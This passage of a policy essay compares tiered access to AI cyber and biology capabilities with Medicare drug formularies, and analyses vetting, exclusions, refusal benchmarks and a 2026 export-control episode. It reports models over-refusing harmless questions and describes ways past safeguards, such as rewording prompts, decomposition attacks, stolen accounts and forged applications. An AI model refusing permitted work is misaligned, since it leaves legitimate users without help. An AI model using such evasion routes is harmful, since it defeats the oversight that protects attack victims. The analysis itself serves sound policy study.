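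Anthropic effectively applies the same step therapy rule at the top of its programme, where an organisation that wants Specialized Access must detail the activities it can't accomplish with Red Team Access. Nobody has to show that the public models were inadequate before applying for Defense Access, or that Defense Access was inadequate before applying for Red Team Access. But many applicants will try a lower tier first, because Anthropic lets those who qualify for one use it while it reviews the rest of their application. It also advises organisations to reserve Specialized Access for the small group whose work Red Team Access still blocks.

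OpenAI has a softer version. In May it recommended that most defenders start with trusted access to the ordinary model, and said the specialised model was relevant only when authorised work still ran into refusals. It now recommends Daybreak Blue in the same way. This is guidance on choosing a tier, and OpenAI does not say that applicants for Red must prove that Blue was inadequate.

The rule works less well as a test in AI than in medicine. If a patient's cholesterol stays high after two months on the first-step drug, the plan learns something about the patient's medical need. If an AI model refuses to write an attack on a power grid's control system, the provider learns what the applicant wants to do, but not why. A criminal planning to attack the grid would find Red Team Access just as inadequate as an engineer hired to test it would. Asking applicants what the lower tier can't do usefully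 keeps the most dangerous access rare, but it doesn't separate misusers from legitimate users. For that, Anthropic has to rely on the other half of the requirement, proof that the applicant has authority to test the system.

### Quantity limits

A drug plan might pay for nine migraine tablets a month and ask the doctor to justify any more. Such a limit can reduce waste and catch dangerously high doses.

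Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 cap the number of people with access. Every administrator of the organisation's account counts towards the total, and if the organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until the number comes back down. The organisation can add people without reapplying, but for the two higher tiers they must belong to the team named in its application. The caps reduce the number of people who might misuse the model or have their accounts stolen, but one approved user could still do a great deal of harm. Anthropic also limits how much subscribers can use Mythos, but it applies the same limits to its public Fable models, and they serve to ration computing power rather than to restrict attacks.

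A low cap on the amount of AI use would probably do little good. An extra packet of migraine tablets adds a predictable amount of drug, whereas a single working exploit can be copied and used against thousands of computers. A cap would hinder a defender checking a large body of code long before it stopped an attacker who needed only one flaw.

Providers can instead limit the kind of output that users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that risk is highest when users can direct the model themselves. The company's Claude Security product therefore runs Mythos in the background to scan a customer's code, and returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask the model for an exploit, much as a patient who receives an injection at a clinic does not get the bottle.

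Anthropic applies the same idea to companies that want to build on its models. A verified firm can apply to run a service in which its own staff use Claude and customers receive only the finished work. It can also apply to sell a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. A defensive product that only lists flaws in code still carries some risk, because an attacker could use it to scan stolen code, but the attacker would have to turn the findings into working attacks without the model's help.

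### Exclusion

Medicare's drug benefit excludes some drugs, such as those used for cosmetic purposes or hair growth. The pharmacy's claim identifies the product by a code, so a plan can automatically enforce an outright exclusion.

Anthropic prohibits certain activities in every tier, including Specialized Access:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system so that nobody else can use it
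- physical-world damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

In May OpenAI likewise said that its safeguards would still block verified defenders from stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. Daybreak is for authorised defensive work, and OpenAI's general usage policies still apply to it. Anthropic's cyber tiers also leave its biology safeguards in place, so a firm with the highest cyber access gets no additional help with biological viruses.

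These exclusions are harder to enforce than a drug plan's because many of them depend on what someone intends to do. The ban on stated malicious intent stops only people who state it, so an extortionist can ask for the same exploit as a penetration tester and leave out the plan to demand money. Exclusions based on a technique are easier to apply but can stop legitimate work. For example, a company that wants to test whether its own website would survive a denial-of-service attack appears to have no tier to apply for.

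OpenAI's August announcement includes a request close to this line, for a tool that gets around the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in to websites. A red team might need this tool to show a client what an intruder could steal, but a thief could use the same code. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is in OpenAI's top tier, wrote it. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with and without the separate safeguards, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's previous specialised model.

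### How much each tier unlocks

OpenAI's published figures show how much its tiers matter for the most sensitive requests. Its internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, measures how often a model responds to requests such as getting past a login check or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with the public safeguards and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue. The specialised models completed far more, with 57.3 percent for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 95.0 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

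The 57.3 percent figure belongs to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model that security researchers had criticised for its persistent refusals, and does not represent a middle tier. Someone applying in August chose between 2 percent and 95 percent. For these requests, almost all of the change between public access and Red comes at the step from Blue to Red. A copayment has a much more gradual effect, since many patients keep paying when it rises.

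Blue makes so little difference because it removes only the public model's separate screening system. The model keeps its trained tendency to refuse, which by itself blocks 98 percent of the requests in this test. GPT-5.6-Cyber is trained differently, which removes most of that tendency.

Blue could still add more risk than half a percentage point. A completion rate for a fixed set of requests doesn't measure what happens when a determined user keeps rewording them. If such a user gets the public model to help, the screening system may still block the answer. Blue doesn't have that second layer, so OpenAI depends more on vetting users properly and noticing misuse.

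Blue is also much more useful than these figures imply, because OpenAI chose the test to measure the kind of work that Red is for. Most defenders spend their time on other work, such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins, where Blue removes many obstacles. The May example shows the same pattern one level down, since verification was enough to get an exploit written, but only the specialised model would run it against a live target. Each higher tier unlocks further types of request, but any particular type usually goes from refused to allowed at a single tier.

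A model can also complete a request without doing it well. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of turning known flaws into working exploits, but Sol did better on a harder one under the standard step limit. Sol also scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws, possibly because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter reports. So Red users get some additional skill, but mostly they get fewer refusals on tasks the public model already has the skills to do.

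For these requests, nearly all the protection therefore depends on the single decision to approve or reject someone for Red. A misuser whom OpenAI rejects gains little from Blue as long as the model's refusals hold, but one approved by mistake gets almost everything at once.

### Tiers for drugs and tiers for people

A formulary sorts drugs into tiers, so a plan can set copayments without knowing anything about its members. One member can take a tier-1 drug for cholesterol and a tier-3 drug for asthma on the same day. The plan looks at the individual patient only when it adds prior authorization or step therapy.

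AI access programmes sort users. Two people can send the same prompt to GPT-5.6 Sol and get different results because only one of them has Daybreak Blue. Nearly all access above the public level therefore works like prior authorization rather than an ordinary copayment tier.

Mistakes are easier to find in a drug plan than in an AI programme. If a plan puts a good drug in the wrong tier, all the members who need it pay too much, but the plan can find the mistake by studying the drug and correct it for everyone at once. If an AI provider puts an attacker in the wrong tier, the mistake affects one account among thousands and may stay hidden until the attacker does something noticeable. A user's tier can also be stolen or shared. This is more dangerous than a patient borrowing another member's insurance card to get a cheaper drug, because a criminal who takes over a Red account gets a model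 that will write attacks.

Price plays almost no part in deciding who gets into the AI programmes. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage to Glasswing. After that, it planned to charge participants $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced. In September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people protecting essential services. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind for approved projects such as disease surveillance, but buying a subscription doesn't give anyone access to the model. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* explains that OpenAI wants advanced AI to give an advantage to those who prevent and respond to biological threats. Drug plans charge more for higher tiers to discourage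 their use, whereas AI companies often subsidise the users they approve.

The table matches each formulary tool to its closest counterpart in AI:

| Tool | In a drug plan | Closest AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered copayment | Patients pay more for drugs in higher tiers | Almost none, since providers charge for use but subsidise many approved users | Paying more does not get anyone into a higher tier |
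| Prior authorization | The plan approves a drug for a patient | Applications for Daybreak, the Cyber Verification Program and GPT-Rosalind | One approval covers a person or organisation for many kinds of request |
| Step therapy | The patient tries a preferred drug first | Applicants for Specialized Access detail what Red Team Access can't do | A failed treatment is evidence of medical need, but a refused request is not evidence of good intentions |
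| Quantity limit | The plan caps the amount of a drug | Limits of 75 and 25 users, and products that return only findings or patches | The limits apply to people or types of output, not the amount of cyber work |
| Exclusion | The plan doesn't pay for the drug | Activities banned in every tier | Many bans depend on the user's purpose, which the provider has to infer |

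## Who assigns the tiers, and what a refused user can do

A Medicare drug plan must let a committee make part of the decision about which tier a drug belongs in, and outsiders can overrule the plan when a patient objects. AI companies mostly decide for themselves which tier a capability belongs in, such as whether writing an exploit belongs in Red Team Access, although the US government made these decisions for a few weeks in June 2026.

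### The committee

Federal rules require every Medicare drug plan with a formulary to have a pharmacy and therapeutics committee develop and review it. Most of the members must be practising doctors or pharmacists. At least one doctor and one pharmacist must have no conflict of interest involving the plan or drug manufacturers, according to FindLaw's copy of the regulation as it stood in January 2025.

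The committee considers whether a drug has any advantage in safety or effectiveness that justifies its place on the list or in a particular tier. It must base clinical decisions on scientific evidence and record its decisions in writing. It also approves the clinical criteria for prior authorization, step therapy and quantity limits.

Tier assignment depends largely on whether two products are equivalent. This is easy to judge for a generic with the same active ingredient as a brand, because the Food and Drug Administration publishes ratings of which products are interchangeable. It is harder to judge whether two different drugs for the same condition work equally well for most patients. If the committee sees no clinical reason to prefer one of them, the plan can assign their tiers by net price, which is the price after the manufacturer's rebate.

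Two independent members may have little influence on a committee whose other members can work for the plan. In an older review, the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found that most committees defined conflicts of interest narrowly and that many let members judge their own. It also found that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, did not adequately check whether the two independent members were independent. The regulation now calls for an objective party to decide whether a member's financial interests are a conflict. But CMS rejected another of the inspector general's recommendations, to define pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs) as entities that could benefit from coverage decisions.

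### How a dearer drug gets a better tier

PBMs can benefit a great deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that two insulins work equally well. The first has a list price of $300 a month and a $200 rebate, so its net price is $100. The second costs $120 and has no rebate. If the whole rebate goes to the plan, the first insulin is cheaper overall and the plan has a good reason to prefer it.

The patient pays more for the first insulin because coinsurance is usually a percentage of the price before the rebate. At 25 percent, the patient pays $75 for the first insulin instead of $30 for the second. After the rebate, the plan pays $25 for the first instead of $90 for the second.

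If the PBM keeps $50 of the rebate, the first insulin costs the plan and the patient a combined $150, which is $30 more than the second. The plan still saves money by preferring the first, because it pays $75 instead of $90, and the PBM gets $50 that it would not get from the second. The patient and the manufacturer that set the lower price both lose.

The Federal Trade Commission made a similar allegation in 2024, when it sued the three largest PBMs: Express Scripts, CVS Caremark and Optum Rx. According to the FTC, they pushed insulin manufacturers to compete for preferred coverage by offering larger rebates off the list price rather than lower net prices. The PBMs kept some or all of the rebates and collected fees that rose with the list price. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the suit accused them of unfairly excluding cheaper insulin products.

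Two of the three companies have settled. Express Scripts settled in February 2026, accepting a 10-year agreement and three years of outside monitoring. Caremark followed on 14 July, according to Mintz's *FTC Reaches Second Insulin Pricing Settlement* (2026). Its proposed order would stop it from discriminating against versions of a drug with a low list price on its standard formularies, and would require a standard contract in which manufacturers' fees don't depend on list prices. Optum reached a tentative deal in June, according to Olsen's *UnitedHealth, FTC reach proposed settlement in insulin case* (2026). By mid-July the FTC had withdrawn that case from adjudication to consider the deal.

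The FTC estimates that the Caremark settlement will save consumers up to $8.5 billion over ten years. NCPA, a pharmacists' trade association, reports in *Democrats attack FTC settlements with PBMs* (2026) that congressional Democrats criticized the Express Scripts and Caremark settlements for including no fines or admissions of wrongdoing. The allegations therefore remain unproven. But the incentive in the insulin example exists even if no one breaks the law. A committee of conscientious doctors would not remove it, because they could correctly find the two insulins equivalent and leave the choice between them to people who profit from the more expensive one.

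### Exceptions and appeals

Even a well-chosen tier will be wrong for some patients, because the committee chooses it for the typical patient. Medicare therefore lets patients ask for an exception. A tiering exception lets the patient get a non-preferred drug at the lower charge of a preferred tier. A formulary exception covers a drug that isn't on the list, or waives a requirement such as step therapy.

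Either kind needs a supporting statement from the doctor. For a tiering exception, CMS requires the doctor to explain why the preferred drugs would not serve this patient as well. Under Blue Cross NC's *Tier Exception Criteria for Approval*, for example, the patient must have tried at least three lower-tier drugs without success, or the doctor must explain why those drugs would work less well or cause harm. Drugs on the specialty tier aren't eligible.

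A patient whose plan says no can appeal through five further levels. These are the deadlines for decisions about coverage in CMS's *Medicare Prescription Drug (Part D) Coverage Determination/Appeals Process*, the agency's chart for 2026:

| Level | Who decides | Ordinary deadline | Urgent deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | The plan | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| First appeal | The plan | 7 days | 72 hours |
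| Second appeal | An independent review entity | 7 days | 72 hours |
| Third appeal | An administrative law judge, if at least $200 is at stake | 90 days | 10 days |
| Fourth appeal | The Medicare Appeals Council | 90 days | 10 days |
| Judicial review | A federal district court, if at least $1,960 is at stake | None listed | None listed |

The patient has 60 days to file each appeal. For an exception, the first clock starts only when the plan receives the doctor's statement.

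The second appeal matters most because it is the first one that the plan doesn't decide. It goes to an independent review entity, which Medicare Interactive's *Part D Appeals* describes as an outside organisation under contract to Medicare. A patient who files each appeal immediately can have the entity's decision within 17 days of the plan receiving everything it needs, or within a week if the case is urgent. Under CMS's *Coverage Determinations*, the plan must include the information needed to appeal in any unfavourable decision.

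### How AI companies grade capabilities

OpenAI first rates the model as a whole. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, sets two thresholds for each dangerous field. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones.

In biology, a High model could give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological threat. A Critical model could help an expert create a dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a High model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it needs them during development too.

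OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in both fields, and GPT-6 Astra has since reached Critical in cybersecurity. These ratings determine how strong the safeguards must be, but not which requests they should block or which users should be exempt. Researchers have proposed several ways to decide both.

One strategy for cybersecurity is called differential access. The developer rates how dangerous a capability is, then rates the defenders who might use it on how securely they could handle it and how much other people depend on them. The developer promotes access to low-risk capabilities, with incentives if necessary. It manages access to riskier ones by checking users and controlling what each can do. It denies access to the most dangerous ones by default to all but a few. In an extreme case, a government could keep a model to itself and use it to run test attacks for organisations that have no access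 to it themselves.

This approach is attractive because the developer seeks out users. A small water utility might badly need help but fail any test of security expertise. A programme that waits for strong applications will tend to miss it, just as a formulary's exception process misses a patient whose doctor never writes a supporting letter.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes sorting a model's answers instead of the model. A classifier assigns each answer to a content category, and each category has its own credential requirement. In an example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. This resembles a formulary more closely than the companies' programmes do, because it starts by sorting the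 product.

Restricting such ordinary-looking material is meant to stop decomposition attacks, in which someone breaks a harmful question into a series of harmless ones. It could also burden everyone else, but Wybitul estimates that only 0.85 percent of queries would meet any friction even if every question about pathogens required verification. For comparison, one existing safety system wrongly refuses about 0.5 percent of queries.

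That estimate uses data on how people used Anthropic's models and is deliberately an upper limit for this one field. Adding chemistry and cybersecurity would raise it. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens, while a virologist might face the check every day. The figure is good evidence that most people wouldn't notice the system, but it is little help in judging how much the system would hinder the people who need the restricted answers most.

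### Asking experts to draw the line

The AI proposal that looks most like the work of a pharmacy committee is Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions about biology, and each question went through three rounds of expert review. The researchers divided them into three sets:

- 249 questions concern the most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. Models should refuse them for everyone except people who test the safeguards.
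- 149 concern research with notable potential for misuse, such as general methods of engineering viruses. Verified scientists with institutional oversight should get answers.
- 144 are harmless, though some sound alarming. Models should answer them for anyone.

Marshall and colleagues then put the questions to 52 models as an ordinary user would. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the smallest share of the first two sets, at 5.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest, at 96.4 percent. But Sonnet answered only 76.3 percent of the harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98 percent. Most of the harmless questions Sonnet refused were close to the boundary. Only 10 of the 398 questions in the restricted sets drew consistent refusals from every model.

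The researchers also retested four models on 2 July, weeks after the first run, and found that refusal rates had changed for all but Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5 percent of the restricted questions to refusing 73.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2 percent to 52.3 percent. A biologist using one of the other three models could have found the same question newly blocked or newly allowed.

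These are refusal rates, and a model that answers a dangerous question may still answer it badly. The researchers acknowledge that the sorting also rests on expert judgement about where danger begins. Several AI firms helped pay for BioTIER's development, the sort of interest a pharmacy committee would have to examine. Marshall and colleagues report that the funders had no role in the risk categories, the questions or the analysis.

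### Three answers to who should decide

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) grades entire AI systems. The first tier is for learning and is open to anyone, even anonymous users. The second is for research and development, with identity checks that become stricter as the systems become more capable. The third holds frontier systems and is open only to vetted organisations.

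Assessors consider a system's capability, its autonomy, the field in which people will use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. They then assign the highest tier that any of these indicates. A tutoring program that can act on its own for long periods would therefore go into a higher tier, even if its developer offers it purely for education. This rule stops developers from getting a lower tier by describing a system modestly. Taken literally, however, it would put today's leading public models out of reach of ordinary users, who can now use them with certain capabilities blocked.

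Toh and Jain are more useful on who assigns the tiers. Developers can do it themselves, as they do now, which is quick but lacks independent verification. Regulators can set thresholds in law, as the European Union has done for the amount of computing used in training, which carries authority but is slow and coarse. Toh and Jain recommend that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, certify each tier against published evidence.

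The history of formularies supports the argument for independence but suggests that a new body would be harder to make independent than its proponents expect. Medicare has required independent committee members for years, but its inspector general found that nobody was checking them properly. A certifying body would also need deep access to unreleased models, and probably staff who used to work for the companies it assesses.

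### What happened in June 2026

In practice the companies choose their own users. They write the criteria, apply them and judge the results at their own discretion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. An applicant that Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days. That is quicker than most Medicare appeals, but the new application goes back to Anthropic.

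The US government then took over part of this role. On 12 June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected users, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter under export control law. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers to make sure it complied.

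Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government didn't publish the order. Most of what the public knew about the reasons came from Anthropic. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for cybersecurity. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

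Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On the same day, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 customers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version of Mythos, was still unavailable. The Commerce Department ended its directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. Sol later became OpenAI's general-purpose public model.

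Nationality is a very crude test of who might misuse a model. The order locked out foreign engineers at Anthropic but left any American criminal eligible in principle. Because Anthropic responded by closing the models to everybody, the order did not distinguish between users at all for those two weeks. Officials may have had evidence that justified the urgency, but outsiders could not assess it.

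Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest models: "No law. No process. No oversight." The security expert Alex Stamos said almost nobody in the industry believed the action against Anthropic had a factual basis. OpenAI said that this kind of government approval should not become the long-term default. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

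### Who is left out

A security firm with access to the best model may find flaws that its competitors can't and build products they can't match. Axios therefore calls the AI companies kingmakers. A provider that gives only a few firms early access makes them likely to win, even if it doesn't intend to.

Anthropic sells Claude Security while deciding which security firms can build products on Mythos, so it may be competing with the firms whose access it controls. There is no evidence that it has turned down a rival for commercial reasons. Still, its position resembles that of a pharmacy benefit manager, which draws up the formulary and earns more from some choices than from others.

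Anthropic answers complaints about blocked work by saying it is being deliberately conservative at launch. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research and labs, told Axios that this meant some legitimate security work would be routed away from Fable 5. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary policy, since a provider can widen access later but can't undo an attack. Anthropic has widened access, from a few dozen organisations in April to more than 200 companies and governments by June. But two months is a long time for a security firm to wait when a competitor already has access.

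In *Cut Off*, published before the June order, the policy writer Anton Leicht makes a broader argument. He expects access to frontier AI to become scarce for three reasons that reinforce one another. Developers will hold back dangerous capabilities and restrict access to stop rivals from using their models' answers to train cheaper ones. Computing power is limited, so every new user takes capacity from somebody else. And once the US government controls access for security reasons, it may use that control as leverage in trade and other disputes.

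Leicht predicts that the best models will go first to American security agencies, then to trusted American firms, and later to companies that can afford the lawyers and lobbyists to get onto the list. Start-ups, poorer users and most other countries would wait months and might then get only a limited product.

The June order bore out the third part of this argument within weeks, at least for foreigners. Later events fit it less well, since both companies have opened programmes to organisations abroad and OpenAI has promised subsidies for defenders of essential services. These programmes address the complaint about money better than the one about control, because a hospital abroad can get a subsidy and still lose its access overnight through a decision in Washington.

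Credential requirements can also exclude legitimate users. Wybitul warns that a biosafety certificate issued by only some countries would keep out legitimate researchers elsewhere, and suggests that providers approve them by hand in the meantime. Manual approval would be the AI version of a formulary exception, and providers could offer it with little effort.

### Which safeguards would carry over

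Deadlines would be the easiest part of the formulary model to copy. Anthropic already sets targets for two of its three tiers, although it is missing the one for Red Team Access. The law requires Medicare plans to meet their deadlines, but an applicant can only wait if Anthropic misses a target.

Advance notice would also work well for AI access. A Medicare plan that moves a drug to a worse tier must give affected patients 30 days' notice, or a month's supply on the old terms along with the notice. It must explain the change and list alternatives. Sensibly, the plan can remove a drug at once and explain afterwards if the Food and Drug Administration considers it unsafe. An AI provider could likewise make changes immediately when it discovers a dangerous gap in its safeguards, and give advance notice of all others. The shifts that Marshall and colleagues measured suggest that users would benefit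 from this notice.

A drug plan can tell a patient exactly why it refused a drug, so that the patient can supply the missing test result, and nobody is worse off. Giving reasons is harder for an AI provider, because an attacker who learns exactly why an application failed can fix the forgery. The provider could reasonably tell applicants that a document is missing or out of date without revealing how it detected a false one.

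Outside review is also harder for AI access than for drugs, because a mistake can do much more harm. If Medicare's independent reviewer wrongly approves a drug, the plan pays for medicine the patient didn't need, whereas wrongly approving a Red Team application may give a criminal a model that writes attacks. An outside reviewer should therefore probably not be able to grant the most dangerous access itself. It could still send a case back for different staff to decide again, and check whether the provider treats competitors the same as other applicants. Binding decisions make more sense for lower tiers such as Defense Access, where a mistake is less serious.

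Medicare's conflict-of-interest rules are worth copying in a stricter form. The insulin case suggests that the rules should cover anyone who earns money from the committee's decisions, as well as its members. An AI provider would then keep staff who sell security products out of decisions about rival firms, and have an outsider confirm that they were kept out.

All of these protections rest on a patient's legal right to a Medicare benefit, which lets the patient go to court when a plan wrongly withholds it. A security firm has no comparable right to a private company's model, so it can appeal a refusal only if the provider offers an appeal or a legislature requires one. When the government made the decision in June, the applicant could not read the order. The case for a formal process is stronger for government decisions, because the government can cut an applicant off from every American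 provider at once.

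## Why a graded cost deters the wrong people

A copayment saves a drug plan money no matter which patients it deters. An AI provider that puts a hurdle in front of a dangerous capability benefits only when the hurdle deters misusers, and loses something whenever it deters a legitimate user. Whether the hurdle is worthwhile depends on how differently the two groups respond to it, and we can calculate how large that difference must be with simple algebra.

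### The algebra of a hurdle

Suppose that N_L legitimate users and N_M misusers want access to a capability. Each legitimate user produces an average benefit b for society, and each misuser causes an average harm h. The provider chooses a level of friction, c, which could be a fee, a form, a wait or an identity check. S_L(c) is the share of legitimate users who still get access at that level, and S_M(c) is the share of misusers who do. The net value of offering the capability is

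V(c) = N_L · S_L(c) · b − N_M · S_M(c) · h

More friction lowers both shares. A small increase in c helps if it prevents more harm than it destroys benefit:

N_M · h · |S_M′(c)| > N_L · b · |S_L′(c)|

Here S′ is the rate at which a share changes as c rises. If the provider adds a single hurdle where there was none, and it deters a fraction d_M of misusers and d_L of legitimate users, the condition becomes

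d_M / d_L > (N_L · b) / (N_M · h)

The left side is the hurdle's selection, and the right side is the total benefit of open access divided by its total harm. So the more good a capability does relative to its harm, the more selective a hurdle must be.

Suppose 100,000 legitimate users each produce $2,000 of benefit and 10 misusers each cause $5 million of harm. These figures and the responses below are invented. Open access produces $200 million of benefit and $50 million of harm, so a hurdle prevents more harm than the benefit it loses only if the percentage of misusers it deters is more than four times the percentage of legitimate users it deters.

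| | No hurdle | A fee | A check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users who leave | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| Misusers who leave | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Benefit lost | $0 | $40 million | $10 million |
| Harm avoided | $0 | $5 million | $45 million |
| Net value | $150 million | $115 million | $185 million |

The fee has a selection of 0.5 and leaves society $35 million worse off, while the check has a selection of 18 and leaves society $35 million better off.

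The fee would not be justified even if each misuser caused much more harm. At $40 million per misuser, the fee breaks even, because it prevents $40 million of harm and destroys $40 million of benefit. But open access would then cause $400 million of harm for $200 million of benefit, so the provider would do better to withdraw the capability altogether.

The same is true of any hurdle that deters a larger share of legitimate users than of misusers. In this model, such a hurdle is never the best option. If open access does more good than harm, adding the hurdle makes things worse. If open access does more harm than good, the total is still negative with the hurdle, and closing access would bring it to zero.

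The model treats everyone in a group as average, but the people who leave over a fee usually aren't. If a $500 fee drives away 20,000 legitimate users because none of them would pay that much, their total personal loss is less than $10 million, well below the $40 million in the table. However, b is the benefit to society, and a volunteer who maintains free software may personally gain nothing from finding a flaw that endangers millions of people. The misusers who leave are also likely to be those with the least to gain, so each departure may prevent less harm than average.

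The provider receives the fee, so society doesn't lose that money, but the time applicants spend on a check is lost. If each of the 95,000 remaining legitimate users spent an hour worth $50 on the check, society would lose another $4.75 million. The check would still be about $30 million better than open access.

### Why overspending is easier to price

In moral hazard, each patient who overuses drugs wastes a small amount of money, and the plan's members share the cost. The waste matters only because many patients overuse drugs in the same way. A copayment that removes a tenth of the low-value prescriptions removes about a tenth of the waste, almost regardless of which prescriptions they are. A plan that sets the copayment too low can raise it the following year.

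The victims of a cyberattack are usually outsiders who never agreed to share its cost. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists ransoms of $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million from the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026. Victims also lose business and pay for lawyers and recovery, and these losses can exceed the ransom. After a data breach, a court ordered the credit firm Equifax to spend at least $1 billion on security improvements alone.

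A few attacks also cause much of the harm. North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, about 340 times the ransom Colonial paid. A hurdle that stopped hundreds of ordinary extortionists could therefore prevent less harm than one that stopped only this group. Stolen money can at least be replaced, but a provider cannot recall a pathogen once someone has released it.

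### When a hurdle works as a filter

In economic theory, a hurdle can sort people without anyone having to examine them. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, asked how a government can help people in need when it can't tell who they are. They called a pure burden, such as a tedious application procedure, an "ordeal". Suppose one applicant would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another would gain 10. A procedure that reduces wellbeing by 11 units would deter the second applicant but leave the first with a net gain of 89.

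A graded cost works when the people who gain most from access are the people the government wants to help. In *Strategic Sorting*, Zeckhauser makes the same presumption about waiting times in health care, where people who value treatment more are expected to put up with more to get it. That may often be fair for patients, though research on copayments gives reasons to doubt it even there. With a dangerous AI capability, the person who gains most can be the one the government wants to keep out. If a thief expects to gain 100 units from access and a volunteer defender expects to gain 10, a procedure with a burden of 11 units deters the defender but not the thief.

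Making an ordeal harsher doesn't necessarily help either. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* describes a field experiment with a cash-transfer programme in Indonesia. Requiring people to apply could lead them to sort themselves, but moving the application site further away screened out roughly equal shares of rich and poor. The researchers estimated that the extra selection would become detectable only if waiting times rose dramatically, for instance by tripling to nine hours or more. In the algebra above, a hurdle that deters equal shares of both groups has a selection of one. The harm it prevents exceeds the benefit it destroys only when open access is already doing net harm.

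Nichols and Zeckhauser conclude that a restriction has to burden impostors substantially more than intended recipients. In one of their examples, a government pays $5,000 to people who report an income of $1,000. The intended recipients spend $2,000 a year on modest housing, but some claimants are hiding another $9,000 of income and live somewhere better. If the government instead gives $3,000 in cash and $2,000 worth of modest housing, the intended recipients are no worse off, but the impostors get housing they value at less than $2,000.

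Claude Security, an Anthropic product that returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes, applies much the same idea. A company that wants to repair its own code loses little by receiving a fix without an exploit, but an attacker loses most of what they wanted. This is a far better filter than a queue or a fee because it makes the product less useful specifically for misuse. However, it doesn't serve penetration testers, whose legitimate work requires the exploit.

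### A price or a prohibition

According to a 1985 review in the magazine *Regulation*, law professor Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) distinguishes two ways to discourage harmful behaviour. A price is money people pay to do something permitted, and a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?* gives parking and drunk driving as examples. Many people treat a parking ticket as the cost of a convenient space, and repeat offenders rarely pay more. Courts readily increase the penalty for repeated drunk driving because they want people to stop.

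Under Cooter's rule, officials should set a price if they can measure the harm of each act but don't know how much of the activity is best, and a sanction if they know the right amount but can't measure the harm of each act.

A drug plan knows how many extra dollars a brand-name drug costs but not which patients need it, so a charge is a sensible tool. A provider that wants to prevent extortion knows that the right number of attacks is zero, but nobody can say beforehand whether a particular attack will cost $10,000 or $100 million, so a sanction suits it better. Unlike a price, a sanction can also take account of intent, which is often the only difference between an attacker and a tester.

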